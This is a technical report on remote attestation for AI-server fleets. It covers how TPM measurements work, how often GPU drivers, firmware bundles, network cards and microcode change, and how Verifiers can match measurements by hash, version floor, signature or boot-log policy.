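# Keeping Reference Measurements Current When Fleet Firmware Changes Often

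## What reference measurements are and how often updates change them

Remote attestation lets one computer check which firmware and software another is running. As the computer being checked starts up, it takes a fingerprint of each component. It signs the set of fingerprints with a key that its ordinary software cannot read and sends the result to the other computer, which compares each fingerprint with a list of expected ones. Engineers call the entries on that list reference values, known-good values or golden measurements.

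A bank's server might refuse to transact with a machine that fails this comparison. A manufacturer might withhold a machine-learning model from a device until it passes. In data centres full of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, operators and their customers can use attestation to confirm that thousands of machines run the intended firmware.

Every legitimate firmware update gives the updated component a new fingerprint, so a machine that has just installed a security fix will fail the comparison until somebody adds the new value to the list. The amount of work this creates depends on how many components a server measures and how often their makers release new versions.

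### Who does what in an attestation

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe an architecture with the abbreviation RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS. The document appeared in January 2023. It prescribes no message format and applies to any kind of processor. Five of its roles matter here:

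- The Attester is the machine or device under examination. It produces Evidence, a signed report of measurements of itself.
- The Verifier compares the Evidence with reference values, applies a policy, and issues an attestation result.
- The Relying Party acts on that result, for instance by sending the Attester confidential data or by refusing to.
- The Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for things that the Attester cannot show about itself, such as that its signing key sits inside genuine hardware. These signed statements are Endorsements.
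- The Reference Value Provider, again typically the manufacturer, supplies the reference values.

One organisation can hold several roles. In NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview*, the graphics processing unit (GPU) is the Attester. NVIDIA runs a manifest service that supplies signed reference values, and the Verifier is either another NVIDIA cloud service or a program the customer runs. An operator that builds its own operating-system image has to act as Reference Value Provider for that image, since no chip maker knows its hash. A Verifier for a whole server therefore depends on several providers, and its list of reference values is complete only when the slowest provider has supplied its values.

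*Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) divides the exchange into four steps: the Verifier generates a random challenge, sends it to the device, receives a proof of the device's state that incorporates the challenge, and checks the proof. The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an answer that the device gave before the attack. To check the proof, the Verifier must already have the list of valid states, called reference values.

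A fresh challenge shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may sign values it collected at boot long before. A server that has downloaded new firmware but not yet restarted will correctly report the old boot measurement, because it is still running the old firmware. For components that a machine measures at boot, the restart is therefore the event that matters to the Verifier.

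### How a machine produces a measurement

A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number computed from the contents of a file. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated number. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as the first.

Each component has to hash the next one before starting it, because an altered component could otherwise report the hash of the original. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The start-up code hashes the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel. Nothing runs before the start-up code to measure it, so an Endorser has to vouch for it.

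The hashes then need a home that later software cannot rewrite. On many servers this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with a set of registers. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation of an open-source Verifier, explains how they work. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register:

new value = H(old value, measurement)

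H is the hash function, which takes the old value and the new measurement joined together. The result overwrites the old value. Only a restart clears the register.

In a simplified example, suppose the register holds three digits, and H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The machine boots once before its bootloader is updated and once after.

| Component | Measurement before | Register before | Measurement after | Register after |
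|---|---|---|---|---|
| (restart) | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Host firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 77 | 961 | 80 | 964 |
| Kernel | 905 | 632 | 905 | 653 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value changes from 632 to 653 because the bootloader changed. Unlike this toy function, a real hash function such as SHA-256 cannot be run backwards to work out which measurement would return the register to 632. Malicious software that loads late in the boot therefore cannot restore the expected value to hide what came earlier.

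The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of every measurement in order. When a challenge arrives, the TPM signs its registers to produce a quote, and the machine sends the quote with the log. The Verifier checks the signature, replays the log through H to confirm that it leads to the signed value, and then looks up each entry in its list of reference measurements. In the toy case, a Verifier with the old list would find 412 and 905 on it but not the bootloader's 80.

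The TPM cannot tell whether a log entry is true. Keylime explains that the Verifier must trust the firmware and the bootloader to write accurate entries, and that it can trust the bootloader's entry for the kernel only after it has recognised the bootloader. A missing reference value is therefore worse near the bottom of the stack than near the top, because the Verifier has no good reason to believe measurements made by a component it does not recognise.

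### Two errors that a bad list causes

The first error occurs when the Verifier lacks a reference value. An uncompromised server installs an update, restarts, and reports a hash that matches none of the Verifier's reference values. This is called an unrecognised measurement. The Verifier cannot tell from the hash alone whether it reflects a new release or tampering. The error can occur from when the first machine runs an update until the Verifier has the reference value for it, a period called the reference lag.

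What happens to the honest server depends on the Relying Party. Birkholz and colleagues mention reducing its access, removing it from service and flagging it for repair. In their architecture, a Relying Party treats a device as non-compliant until it receives a good result. Keylime's threat model includes false failures as a form of attack, because an attacker could use them to set off cascading failures across a network where other systems consume the results. An operator that updates its reference list late can accidentally cause the same cascading failures in its own network.

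The second error occurs when nobody removes an outdated reference value, so the Verifier accepts a version it should reject and raises no alarm. Bootloaders are the standard example. Secure Boot, a feature of host firmware, starts a bootloader only if an authorised vendor signed it, but an old bootloader with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, and attackers have exploited this. According to Keylime, vendors cannot easily revoke the signing keys without leaving many systems unable to start. It recommends having the Verifier check the bootloader's hash against a list of legitimate, up-to-date ones, which works only as long as somebody removes the old hashes from the list.

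Linux provides a small example of such a list going out of date. The kernel's source code contains a table of minimum revisions for Intel microcode, the patchable low-level instructions inside a processor, and uses it to identify processors with old microcode. Vazquez Perez (2025), in the patch *x86/microcode/intel*, proposed updating the table to Intel's August release. He observed that the next kernel was due at the beginning of December, so the information would be almost four months old when it shipped. Intel released more microcode in November, so even the updated table would have been one release behind, and a processor without the November fixes would have passed.

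Sometimes a vendor's rules limit how long an old value can be legitimate. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* does not support rolling back the firmware of its eight-GPU Hopper boards from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier in its secure configuration. Once a server has moved to 1.8.0, a report of 1.7.1 from it needs an explanation, even if the old value has to stay on the list for servers that have not yet updated.

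### The measured parts of an AI server

A large AI server is a collection of small computers. In RATS terms it is a composite device: several parts inside it can produce Evidence of their own, and a lead Attester may gather their reports and pass them on. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, for an eight-GPU server, has 26 rows of component versions. Some are alternatives from competing suppliers, such as Samsung and Micron for the same type of storage drive, so two servers of one model can differ and both be in order. Not every part on the list necessarily reports a measurement; the list covers what an operator can update. The parts that matter most for attestation are these:

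- Host firmware, which NVIDIA calls the SBIOS. It starts the processors, loads the bootloader and writes the first entries in the boot log. Processor microcode can arrive with it, or later from the operating system.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer through which administrators control the server remotely. In the deployment that Keylime uses as its example, the BMC loads the host firmware, so trust in everything later rests on it. On the DGX, the BMC and the SBIOS each have a companion root-of-trust chip with firmware of its own.
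- GPU firmware, or VBIOS, which runs on the accelerator itself.
- Driver microcode, which the GPU driver on the host loads into the accelerator.
- Network cards and switches. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its ConnectX cards in CoRIM, a draft IETF file format, and NVIDIA's *Changes in This Release* moves them to the company's manifest service from firmware version 28.48.1000. A switch that links GPUs can have as many layers as a server: NVIDIA gives an upgrade sequence of BMC, FPGA, root-of-trust chip, CPLD, BIOS and operating system for one model (FPGAs and CPLDs are chips with reprogrammable logic), and adds that not every release touches them all.
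- The host operating system, meaning the bootloader, the kernel and, if the operator turns on Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, individual files as programs open them.

Besides code, NVIDIA's GPU Evidence includes measurements of fixed hardware settings, the state of the hardware after initialisation, and some of the state that changes while the chip is running. A difference in configuration may therefore cause a mismatch even when no version number has changed.

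Updates to different parts also depend on each other. NVIDIA (2026) warns in its June 2026 driver notes that the driver will not initialise on certain Hopper GPUs with a VBIOS older than a stated version. An operator with such GPUs has to update the VBIOS first, so its servers run the new VBIOS with the old driver for a while. The Verifier has to accept that combination as well as the ones before and after it.

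### How often vendors release new versions

Release notes from 2025 and 2026 allow a count for four of these components.

The GPU driver changes most often. NVIDIA maintains several driver branches at a time and, in *Driver Lifecycle*, promises quarterly bug and security releases for each production branch. The R580 branch has been updated more often. NVIDIA (2025) issued the second edition of its release notes, for Windows only, on 28 August 2025. The tenth followed on 15 June 2026, making eight new editions in 291 days, or about ten a year.

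AI servers mostly run Linux, so Linux drivers are the better measure of how often updates arrive. NVIDIA's *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)* (2025) is dated 1 October 2025. NVIDIA released further Linux drivers on 6 November (fourth edition; NVIDIA, 2025), 9 February 2026 (sixth edition; NVIDIA, 2026), 28 April (eighth edition; NVIDIA, 2026) and 15 June. The fifth edition (NVIDIA, 2026), released in January, gives only a Windows version number. There were therefore four further Linux drivers in 257 days, or six if the seventh and ninth editions also contained one, which is about six to nine a year. NVIDIA generates a manifest of reference values as part of each driver build, so each release may mean a new file for the Verifier.

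Operators running more than one driver branch have more updates to track. NVIDIA (2026) also published notes for a newer branch, R595, in April 2026. Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates* policy reports an average of two driver updates a month, including those for consumer cards.

Server firmware comes in bundles. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists four bundles for 2025 (25.04.3, 25.06.4, 25.10.1 and 25.12.2) and two for 2026 up to early July (26.03.2 and 26.07.2). Since August 2024, the version numbers have consisted of the year, the month and a build number, according to NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* (2024).

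A new bundle can leave some of a server's measurements unchanged. NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1* lists no fixes for the BMC or the SBIOS. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists new packages for the motherboard, the other components and the GPU tray, but no SBIOS fixes. The July 2026 bundle has fixes for the BMC and new Secure Boot keys in the SBIOS, but no fixes for the GPU tray, and the file name of its GPU package contains what looks like a date in October 2025. GPU firmware thus seems to change less often than the bundle around it. A GPU firmware update can still be urgent. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a VBIOS fault that made Blackwell GPUs hang after 60 days or more of continuous running.

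NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* lists general releases for the network card in October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026, one every four months. NVIDIA also has a long-term-support track for operators that want fixes without new features, and the October version had received three updates on that track by the June release. The same card can also need different firmware in different machines. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) tells customers with "GB/B" systems to use a separate package instead of the June version. A Verifier that covers a mixed fleet may therefore need several current values for one model of card.

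Intel's microcode is the most regular of the four. Its five releases from August 2025 to August 2026 were 91 or 92 days apart. Developers of IPFire, an open-source firewall, forwarded the first four notices to their mailing list with the release dates in the titles: IPFire's *microcode-20250812 Release* (2025), IPFire's *microcode-20251111 Release* (2025), Tremer's *Release microcode-20260210* (2026) and IPFire's *microcode-20260512 Release* (2026). Intel (2026) issued a security advisory with the fifth release on 11 August, and AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, took it up in *Update Intel CPU microcode to microcode-20260812 release*.

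| Component | Releases counted | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver, R580 branch, Linux | 4 to 6 after the first, October 2025 to June 2026 | 6 to 9 |
| DGX H100/H200 firmware bundle | 4 in 2025; 2 in 2026 by early July | 4 |
| ConnectX-7 firmware, general releases | 3, October 2025 to June 2026 | 3 |
| Intel microcode | 5, August 2025 to August 2026 | 4 |

Together, these come to 17 to 20 vendor releases a year for one server model, or one every 18 to 21 days. The total leaves out the host operating system, the switches and the long-term-support updates. It also includes some microcode updates twice, because a firmware bundle can include microcode that Intel has already released separately.

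### How often operators deploy them

These are vendors' release dates, which do not show when, or whether, operators install the updates. The large operators of AI servers publish no comparable figures for how often they update firmware across a fleet, so the deployment rate has to be assumed.

A machine's measurements probably change less often than new firmware is released. An operator can skip a release, or save up several and install them in one maintenance window. Updating also takes time. NVIDIA estimates that moving a DGX H100 or H200 from the March 2026 bundle to the July one takes about 69 minutes for the processor side, even with parallel updating, and another 11 for the GPU tray. The Blackwell fault is also indirect evidence, because somebody had to run GPUs for 60 days without a restart to encounter it, and the boot measurements of those machines presumably stayed the same throughout.

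The number of changes can also exceed the vendor count, because operators rebuild their own operating-system images and change their own settings on schedules that no release notes list, and each rebuild can alter a measurement.

This report quantifies the consequences using a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, with eight accelerators in each. Unless otherwise stated, the operator rolls out each update evenly over ten days, and the Verifier challenges each server once a day, with the challenges spread evenly over the 24 hours.

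A rollout spread evenly over ten days moves 1,250 servers a day to the new version, or about 52 an hour. The Verifier handles about 520 challenges an hour. If a server does no other work during the 80 minutes that a firmware bundle takes, one rollout uses up about 16,600 server-hours, equivalent to about 70 servers sitting idle throughout the ten days.

Until the last server has restarted, the old and new versions are both legitimate, and the Verifier needs reference values for both. If the operator installed all 17 to 20 vendor releases separately, without overlapping rollouts, the example fleet would be in this mixed state for 170 to 200 days a year. Combining releases into one rollout a quarter would reduce that to 40 days, but would leave some known flaws unpatched for up to three months longer.

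## Choosing what counts as a match

How much work a release creates for the Verifier depends on how the Verifier decides whether a measurement is acceptable. It can look for an exact hash on a list, require a minimum version number, accept any code an approved party has signed, or apply a policy to the machine's boot log. Different components can have different rules, and one component can have several.

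One piece of Evidence can support more than one rule. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it, and a security processor inside the CPU signs a report on the virtual machine's initial state. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the report's fields, which include a hash of the software loaded at launch and the version numbers of the platform's firmware. If the owner signed the expected hash in advance, the report also contains a hash of the owner's key. A Verifier could check any of these fields.

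### Exact hashes

Under this rule, a component passes only if its hash is on the list, so every update needs a new hash on the list before the first machine runs it. In return, no build passes unless somebody has added it. The hardware only has to report a hash.

A matching rule can be stricter than intended. AMD's launch hash depends on the order in which pages of memory load, and a tool for predicting it takes the number of virtual processors as an input. The same software on a larger virtual machine may therefore need another reference value. Red Hat's *为测量的引导证明配置 Keylime*, a page of its Linux manual, warns that the policies its tool generates from one machine's boot log are so strict that any kernel or system update makes the machine fail attestation.

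### Minimum version numbers

A security version number is a counter that a vendor raises when a release fixes a security flaw. The Verifier holds a minimum and accepts any number at or above it. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in the CoRIM format.

A routine update requires no change to the Verifier, because the new release has the same number as the old one or a higher one. The Verifier has to be updated only when the operator wants to reject older releases, and this can happen after the rollout. If the Verifier is updated late, it accepts outdated machines for longer, but it does not reject legitimate ones.

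BootHole, a vulnerability in the GRUB bootloader that became public in 2020, shows how much work matching on a number can save. Many vendors had signed their own builds of GRUB, and PC firmware could block a build only by its certificate or its hash. According to Debian's *SBAT.md*, a design document for the small bootloader shim, blocking the vulnerable builds took three certificates and 150 hashes, which filled 10 kB of the 32 kB that PCs typically have for such entries.

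Shim's developers responded with generation numbers. When vendors fix a flaw in GRUB, they all raise its number, say from 3 to 4, and one entry setting the minimum to 4 blocks every older build. If one vendor gets the fix wrong, it raises a second number that applies only to its own product, so the others don't have to release again. Shim enforces these minimums on the machine itself, but a remote Verifier could save the same work by checking for a minimum number instead of keeping a list of hashes.

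The weakness is that every build with a high enough number passes, including builds nobody meant to deploy. Debian mentions beta releases with experimental kernel code, and products past the end of their support, which people generally no longer check for vulnerabilities. Debian recommends setting the minimum above the highest number of any such build.

The hardware also has to tie the version number to the code, or malicious firmware could report any number. AMD's chips derive the signing key from their own secrets and their firmware versions, so old firmware cannot produce a newer version's key. This protection has failed once. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers extracted the underlying secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which let them forge reports for any version.

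A Verifier that checks AMD's version numbers has a few other things to get right:

- AMD packs several version numbers into one integer, and the Verifier has to compare them separately. Suppose there were two one-digit fields. A minimum of 5 and 9 would pack into 59, and a machine at 6 and 3 into 63. The machine beats the minimum as a whole, but its second component is too old.
- After an update, a chip may keep signing with the key for the previous version until AMD has published the new certificate. A Verifier that raises its minimum too early will reject machines that have already updated.
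- A high version number does not show that a protection is active. Version 5 of the report lists active mitigations in separate fields.

For GPUs, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes the driver and VBIOS versions in the attestation result, along with the outcome of the hash comparison, so a Relying Party can also check versions. These are ordinary product versions, and each driver branch needs its own minimum. An R595 driver from April 2026 has a higher number than an R580 driver from June, but may lack some of the June fixes.

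### Signatures

Here the Verifier keeps a list of trusted signers. Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments inside Amazon's cloud servers, support both this method and exact hash matching. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes six registers, including one that contains a hash of the enclave's image and another that contains a hash of the certificate that signed the image. A rule on the image hash needs editing after every build, while a rule on the certificate stays valid.

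The signer does not have to be the vendor. In a Google tutorial for its Confidential Space service, one fictional bank owns customer data that another wants to query. The data owner audits and signs each new version of the other bank's program. The data owner's access policy contains only the fingerprint of its own key, so the policy does not change when the program does. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, a policy can test either the image's hash or its signature.

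A routine update again requires nothing of the Verifier, but someone has to manage the keys. An enclave will not start if the certificate in its image has expired. *TrustMee* (2026) notes that even when reference values arrive signed, the Verifier still has to decide which authorities may sign them and track revocations.

This rule accepts everything ever signed with that key. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* says that file signatures, unlike file hashes, do not protect against renaming a file or replacing it with an older signed version. For example, an attacker could replace a security monitor with a harmless signed program, and the signature would still be valid.

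For the rule to work, either a trusted part of the machine must check the signature and report who signed, or the machine must send the signature to the Verifier. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can send signatures by including them in its log of files, but the files must be signed, which may mean reinstalling older packages. AMD's security processor checks the signature on the machine. The owner signs a block containing the expected launch hash, and the processor will not start a virtual machine that does not match it. The machine still makes an exact comparison, but the Verifier only has to recognise the owner's key. The block can also hold a version number, so the Verifier can require both the right signer and a recent enough image.

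### Policies over the boot log

A boot log records settings, file names and the kernel's command line as well as hashes, and a Verifier can test any of these. In Keylime's *Use Measured Boot*, the Verifier replays the log against the signed registers, then applies the policy to the log's entries. Keylime's example policy checks, among other things, that Secure Boot is on and that the kernel's command line has the expected form. Neither check needs a new value when the kernel changes.

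The policy determines what gets through. Keylime's default policy, accept-all, does not test the log's contents. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) explains that even a valid log can be incomplete, because if a component never measured the next one, the log has no entry that could fail to match.

Lacko and Švenda tested versions from 2020 to 2025 of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions. They booted each version 1,000 times in virtual machines and intercepted the traffic between the machines and their simulated TPMs. The boot logs agreed with the intercepted traffic, but measurements by systemd's later-running tools and by the Integrity Measurement Architecture were in two other files. A Verifier that requests only the main log cannot explain the values in the registers these measurements go into.

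They also found that systemd's bootloader moved its measurement from register 8 to register 12 in version 251. Such a change can break a policy that looks for an entry in a particular register, even if the policy contains no hashes. Systemd's documentation covers such changes, but Lacko and Švenda found that firmware makers typically do not document what they write to the TPM. Operators may therefore have to write the policy for host firmware from observed logs and test it against each new release.

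### Why combined hashes multiply

Suppose a server measures eight components and the Verifier accepts three versions of each. If the server reports a separate hash for each component, the Verifier needs 8 × 3 = 24 reference values. If it reports one hash of all eight, the Verifier needs a value for every combination of versions, or 3^8 = 6,561. Accepting a fourth version of one component adds one value in the first case and 2,187 in the second.

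A computer can handle 6,561 values easily. The tool systemd-pcrlock, which ties disk encryption keys to a machine's boot state, generates the register values for all combinations of the accepted variants, according to its systemd manual page. This takes fewer than 10,000 hash operations for eight components in one register, but 20 components would produce about 3.5 billion combinations.

*PRA-TLS* (2026), which presents a system for attesting client applications, notes that Linux does not always load kernel modules in the same order, so machines with identical software can have different register values. Five modules that can load in any order multiply the number of possible register values by 120.

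A fleet will usually have far fewer than 6,561 combinations. An operator that finishes each of the eight component rollouts before starting the next will see only nine. If all eight rollouts overlap, the number can reach 2^8 = 256, and skipped releases add more.

Another drawback of combined hashes, even when there are few of them, is that no chip maker can publish one for a whole server if the operator built the kernel.

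An event log avoids the growth because the Verifier uses the combined hash only to check that the log is genuine, then compares the entries one by one. This requires 24 values, regardless of the order of the entries. Separate registers also limit the growth, without a log. If a TPM divides the eight components evenly among four registers, the Verifier needs nine values for each register, or 36 in total.

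Some devices go further and have a slot for each measurement. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists four for the firmware of a ConnectX network card, one for each boot level. The manifest includes only measurements that affect security, so other differences do not need reference values. GPU manifests are similar. In NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, each entry has an index, a flag for whether it is active, and a field for the number of alternatives. The driver and the VBIOS have separate manifests, and NVIDIA's verifier checks that no index is active in both. A new driver therefore needs a new driver manifest but not a new VBIOS manifest.

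The drawback of separate matching is that it accepts all 6,561 combinations of the 24 values, including ones that nobody has tested. NVIDIA supports only certain combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential-computing mode. To enforce this, a Verifier needs a table of permitted combinations as well as the individual hashes. The table can stay short because it covers only the parts that depend on each other.

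### Values per machine, model or profile

The operator also has to decide how many machines can share a set of reference values, though sometimes the hardware determines this. Keylime found that register 1 differs on every machine that boots over the network, because it includes the network card's unique address. In the example fleet, an exact rule for that register would need 12,500 values, and a firmware update that affected it could change them all. systemd warns that the firmware on some machines records things like the current processor voltage or temperature, so no value would work for long on those machines.

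Per-machine values are useful when the Verifier needs to identify a specific machine. AWS has a register for this, which contains a hash of the server's instance ID. For checking firmware, however, per-machine values add a lot of work and little information.

Sharing one set across a whole model is too broad, because servers of the same model can have different firmware versions and parts from different suppliers. NVIDIA Infra Controller, which sets up and manages data-centre servers, uses an intermediate grouping. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* defines a profile as a combination of vendor, BIOS version and product name, such as Lenovo, U8E122J-1.51 and ThinkSystem SR670 V2. Each profile can have several sets of golden values, which NVIDIA calls bundles.

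A BIOS update changes the profile, so the first updated server to report will have no bundle to match:

1. The controller saves the server's report and creates a new profile.
2. It looks for a matching bundle and does not find one.
3. Unless an administrator has set up automatic approval, the server fails attestation and does not receive the certificates it needs to communicate with the controller. It tries again every minute.
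4. An administrator approves the server or its report, and the controller turns the reported values into a bundle.
5. Other servers with the same profile and the same values now pass.

For the example fleet, this could mean one approval instead of 12,500, or a handful if the servers have different parts. However, the controller attests a server mainly when the server first joins and when a customer returns it, so a missing bundle may go unnoticed for some time after the update.

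The controller assumes that the first server is uncompromised, so if that server has malicious firmware, the controller will accept the same firmware on every server with that profile. Comparing the first report with values from the manufacturer would reduce this risk.

A bundle also records the state a server was in, even if that state was wrong. In the Dell boot log that NVIDIA uses as an example, Secure Boot was off. A bundle that included the relevant register from this log would accept servers with Secure Boot off and reject servers with it on. A policy that tests the setting itself, like Keylime's, would avoid this problem.

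Administrators can leave registers out of a bundle, and NVIDIA suggests using past reports to find the ones that rarely change. This reduces the number of approvals but lets some changes go undetected. Without register 2, for example, the controller would not detect a change to the drivers that the firmware loads before the operating system starts.

Finally, grouping by BIOS version does not prevent rollbacks. A server that goes back to an old BIOS also goes back to its old profile, and it will pass if the old bundle is still there. Preventing this also requires a minimum version.

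### How strict to be

The main argument for looser rules is that they require fewer updates. With 17 to 20 vendor releases a year for one server model, exact matching requires frequent changes to the reference values, and each missed change makes uncompromised machines fail. The pressure can lead operators to stop checking altogether, which is worse than maintaining a minimum version. When every server at a new site fails, NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice includes a command that permanently approves all reports, with a caution that it enforces no particular values.

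A signed build can still be vulnerable, like the old bootloaders, or unwanted, like a test version that the operator never chose to run. Google argues that moving from hashes to signatures does not weaken security, because the data owner trusts the same parties as before. This argument is convincing for the two banks, where the data owner inspects and signs each version itself. It is less convincing when the vendor signs, because the data owner then no longer approves individual builds.

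Mistakes are also harder to undo with signatures. A Verifier with a list of hashes can remove a bad build by deleting one line. If it accepts signatures, it has to block that build's hash, raise a minimum version, or get the signer to switch keys and re-sign all the good builds, so a signature rule should normally come with a version floor. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, likewise describes generation numbers as a supplement to certificate checks. But floors can also cause failures. He notes that some vendors' updates in 2024 stopped computers with two operating systems from booting properly.

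Exact hashes make most sense for components near the bottom of the stack, and for those whose vendors publish reference values with each release. Signatures are more practical for large numbers of files. A reasonable mixture for an AI server would be:

| Component | Rule | What an update requires |
|---|---|---|
| Host firmware | Exact hash for each profile, plus a minimum version | A new value for each profile; a higher minimum after a security fix |
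| Processor microcode and security-processor firmware | Minimum version for each field | Nothing at first; a higher minimum after a security fix |
| Bootloader | Exact hash, with shim enforcing generation numbers on the machine | A new value |
| GPU driver and VBIOS | Exact hash in each slot, plus a table of permitted combinations | A new vendor manifest and possibly a new row in the table |
| Network card | Exact hash for each boot level | A new vendor manifest |
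| Operator's kernel image | Signature from the operator's build system, plus a minimum version | Nothing at first; a higher minimum after a security fix |
| Programs and libraries | File signatures, with exact hashes for unsigned files | New hashes for the unsigned files only |
| Secure Boot and other settings | Policy over the boot log | Nothing, unless the entries move or change format |

The choice is most debatable for the kernel image. Signatures suit an operator that rebuilds its images often and is checking its own fleet. An outside Verifier that does not trust the operator gains little from the operator's signature. It would need exact hashes of images that it, or an auditor it trusts, has examined.

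## Producing new values before an update ships

With exact matching, an operator needs the new hash before the first machine restarts into the update. The operator can take the hash from the build system, calculate it from the finished image, check it by rebuilding the software from source, or install the update on one machine and record what the machine reports. Each method requires the operator to trust something and can produce a value that differs from what the fleet later reports.

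### Taking the value from the build

The build system already has the finished file, so it can hash the file as its last step and publish the hash with the release. NVIDIA's build produces manifests for GPU drivers and VBIOS this way. This adds little work, and the value exists before any customer can download the release.

A matching hash shows only that the machine runs what the build system produced. If an attacker has altered the compiler or added code to the source, the malicious build gets a reference value like any other, and every machine that runs it passes.

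A more ordinary failure is that the file changes after the build system has hashed it. A later step might compress the image, append a signature or insert a customer's settings. The build system has to hash exactly the bytes the machine will measure, which may be only part of the file that customers download.

*Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a build system that gives outsiders more evidence of how a file was built. The build runs inside a virtual machine that AMD's SEV-SNP protects from the cloud operator. Small monitoring programs in the virtual machine's kernel record what happens during the build, and the system cryptographically links this record to the finished file and to a list of the file's software components. The processor measures the monitoring programs as part of the initial image, so a Verifier can check them too.

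A customer who cannot inspect every component may still trust certain source repositories. The build system can give that customer a signed log of the repository addresses and the exact source code versions used in the build. The log would expose a build server that secretly compiled different source, but not malicious code in a repository the customer trusts. Galanou and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks on the processor from their threat model.

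The build machine also becomes an Attester with its own reference values. Whenever its maintainers update the build image, the launch hash changes, and customers need the new hash before they can rely on anything the machine builds.

### Calculating the value from the image

Anyone who has the image can work out the measurements without running it. For a TPM boot, they hash each file that the boot process will measure, put the hashes in boot order and apply the register formula. With the toy function used earlier, an operator who knows the new bootloader's measurement is 80 can calculate the final value of 653 before any server restarts.

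The calculation also requires a correct model of the machine. Suppose some servers have an extra card with its own start-up code, which the host firmware measures as 15 before it measures the bootloader:

| Step | Predicted register | Register with the extra card |
|---|---|---|
| Host firmware (412) | 412 | 412 |
| Card's start-up code (15) | – | 899 |
| Bootloader (80) | 964 | 373 |
| Kernel (905) | 653 | 516 |

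The operator hashed every file correctly, but the prediction is wrong for every server with the card. A Verifier that has the boot log will find one unexpected entry, entry 15, and needs one more reference value. A Verifier that has only the final register value needs a separate prediction for each hardware variant. The model is hardest to build for undocumented host firmware.

Measurements of confidential virtual machines are easier to predict because the hardware measures less. According to Galanou and colleagues, the launch measurement usually covers only the virtual firmware. Measured direct boot extends it to the kernel, the initial RAM disk (a small temporary file system that Linux uses early in the boot) and the kernel command line. Whoever prepares the image has all of these, but still needs to know the settings that affect the hash, such as the number of virtual processors.

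The prediction is reliable partly because the measurement excludes changes made after launch. Configuration tools such as cloud-init and Ansible can change the machine after it starts, and services often apply firewall rules and other security settings then, all without altering the launch hash. Updates installed inside the running machine therefore don't trigger false alarms, but the hash also can't be used to detect malicious changes made the same way.

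A Verifier can cover later changes by using the log from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Keylime's policy tool can calculate the expected hashes from a root file system, initial RAM disks or a local repository of RPM packages (Red Hat's package format). The operator can therefore hash a package before any server installs it.

Some files, such as those that contain a random key, will differ from the prediction on every machine. The tool accepts a list of file names and patterns to exclude, and Keylime ignores changes to matching files. This is a quick way to stop false alarms, but it also lets an attacker alter an excluded file without triggering an alarm.

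### Installation scripts and the trusted software repository

Hashing the files in a package is not always enough, because a package can contain scripts that run with administrator rights during installation and change other files. In *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021) tried to make the result of these scripts predictable.

They wanted to stop legitimate updates from looking like tampering. They argued that it was difficult to prepare a complete list of hashes in advance because packages depend on each other, installation order affects the configuration, and security updates arrive unpredictably. Other researchers had proposed in 2015 that packages include a signature for every file. But Linux distributions would have had to change how they make packages, and the signatures would not have covered files that the scripts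 changed.

Ozga and colleagues examined the 11,581 packages in the two main repositories of Alpine Linux, a small, security-focused distribution. About 97.6% had no installation scripts. The scripts in 225 of the other 278 packages could break the integrity check.

Most of the unsafe scripts created users or groups. Linux lists these in a few shared files, with one line for each. Suppose one machine installs a database and then a web server, and another installs them in the opposite order. Their files will contain the same lines in a different order, so the hashes will differ. Ten such packages could be installed in 10!, or about 3.6 million, different orders.

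Their solution was a trusted software repository, which sits between the distribution's servers and the machines that install the packages. It works as follows:

1. The repository downloads the distribution's packages and checks their signatures.
2. It scans all of them for every user and group that any script might create.
3. It rewrites the scripts so that each one creates all of these users and groups, in one fixed order. The shared files then come out the same whichever packages a machine installs.
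4. It calculates the contents of those shared files and signs them, along with every file in each package.
5. It repackages everything and signs the new packages with its own key.
6. When a machine installs a package, the file signatures go onto its disk with the files. IMA includes them in its log, and the Verifier checks them with the repository's public key.

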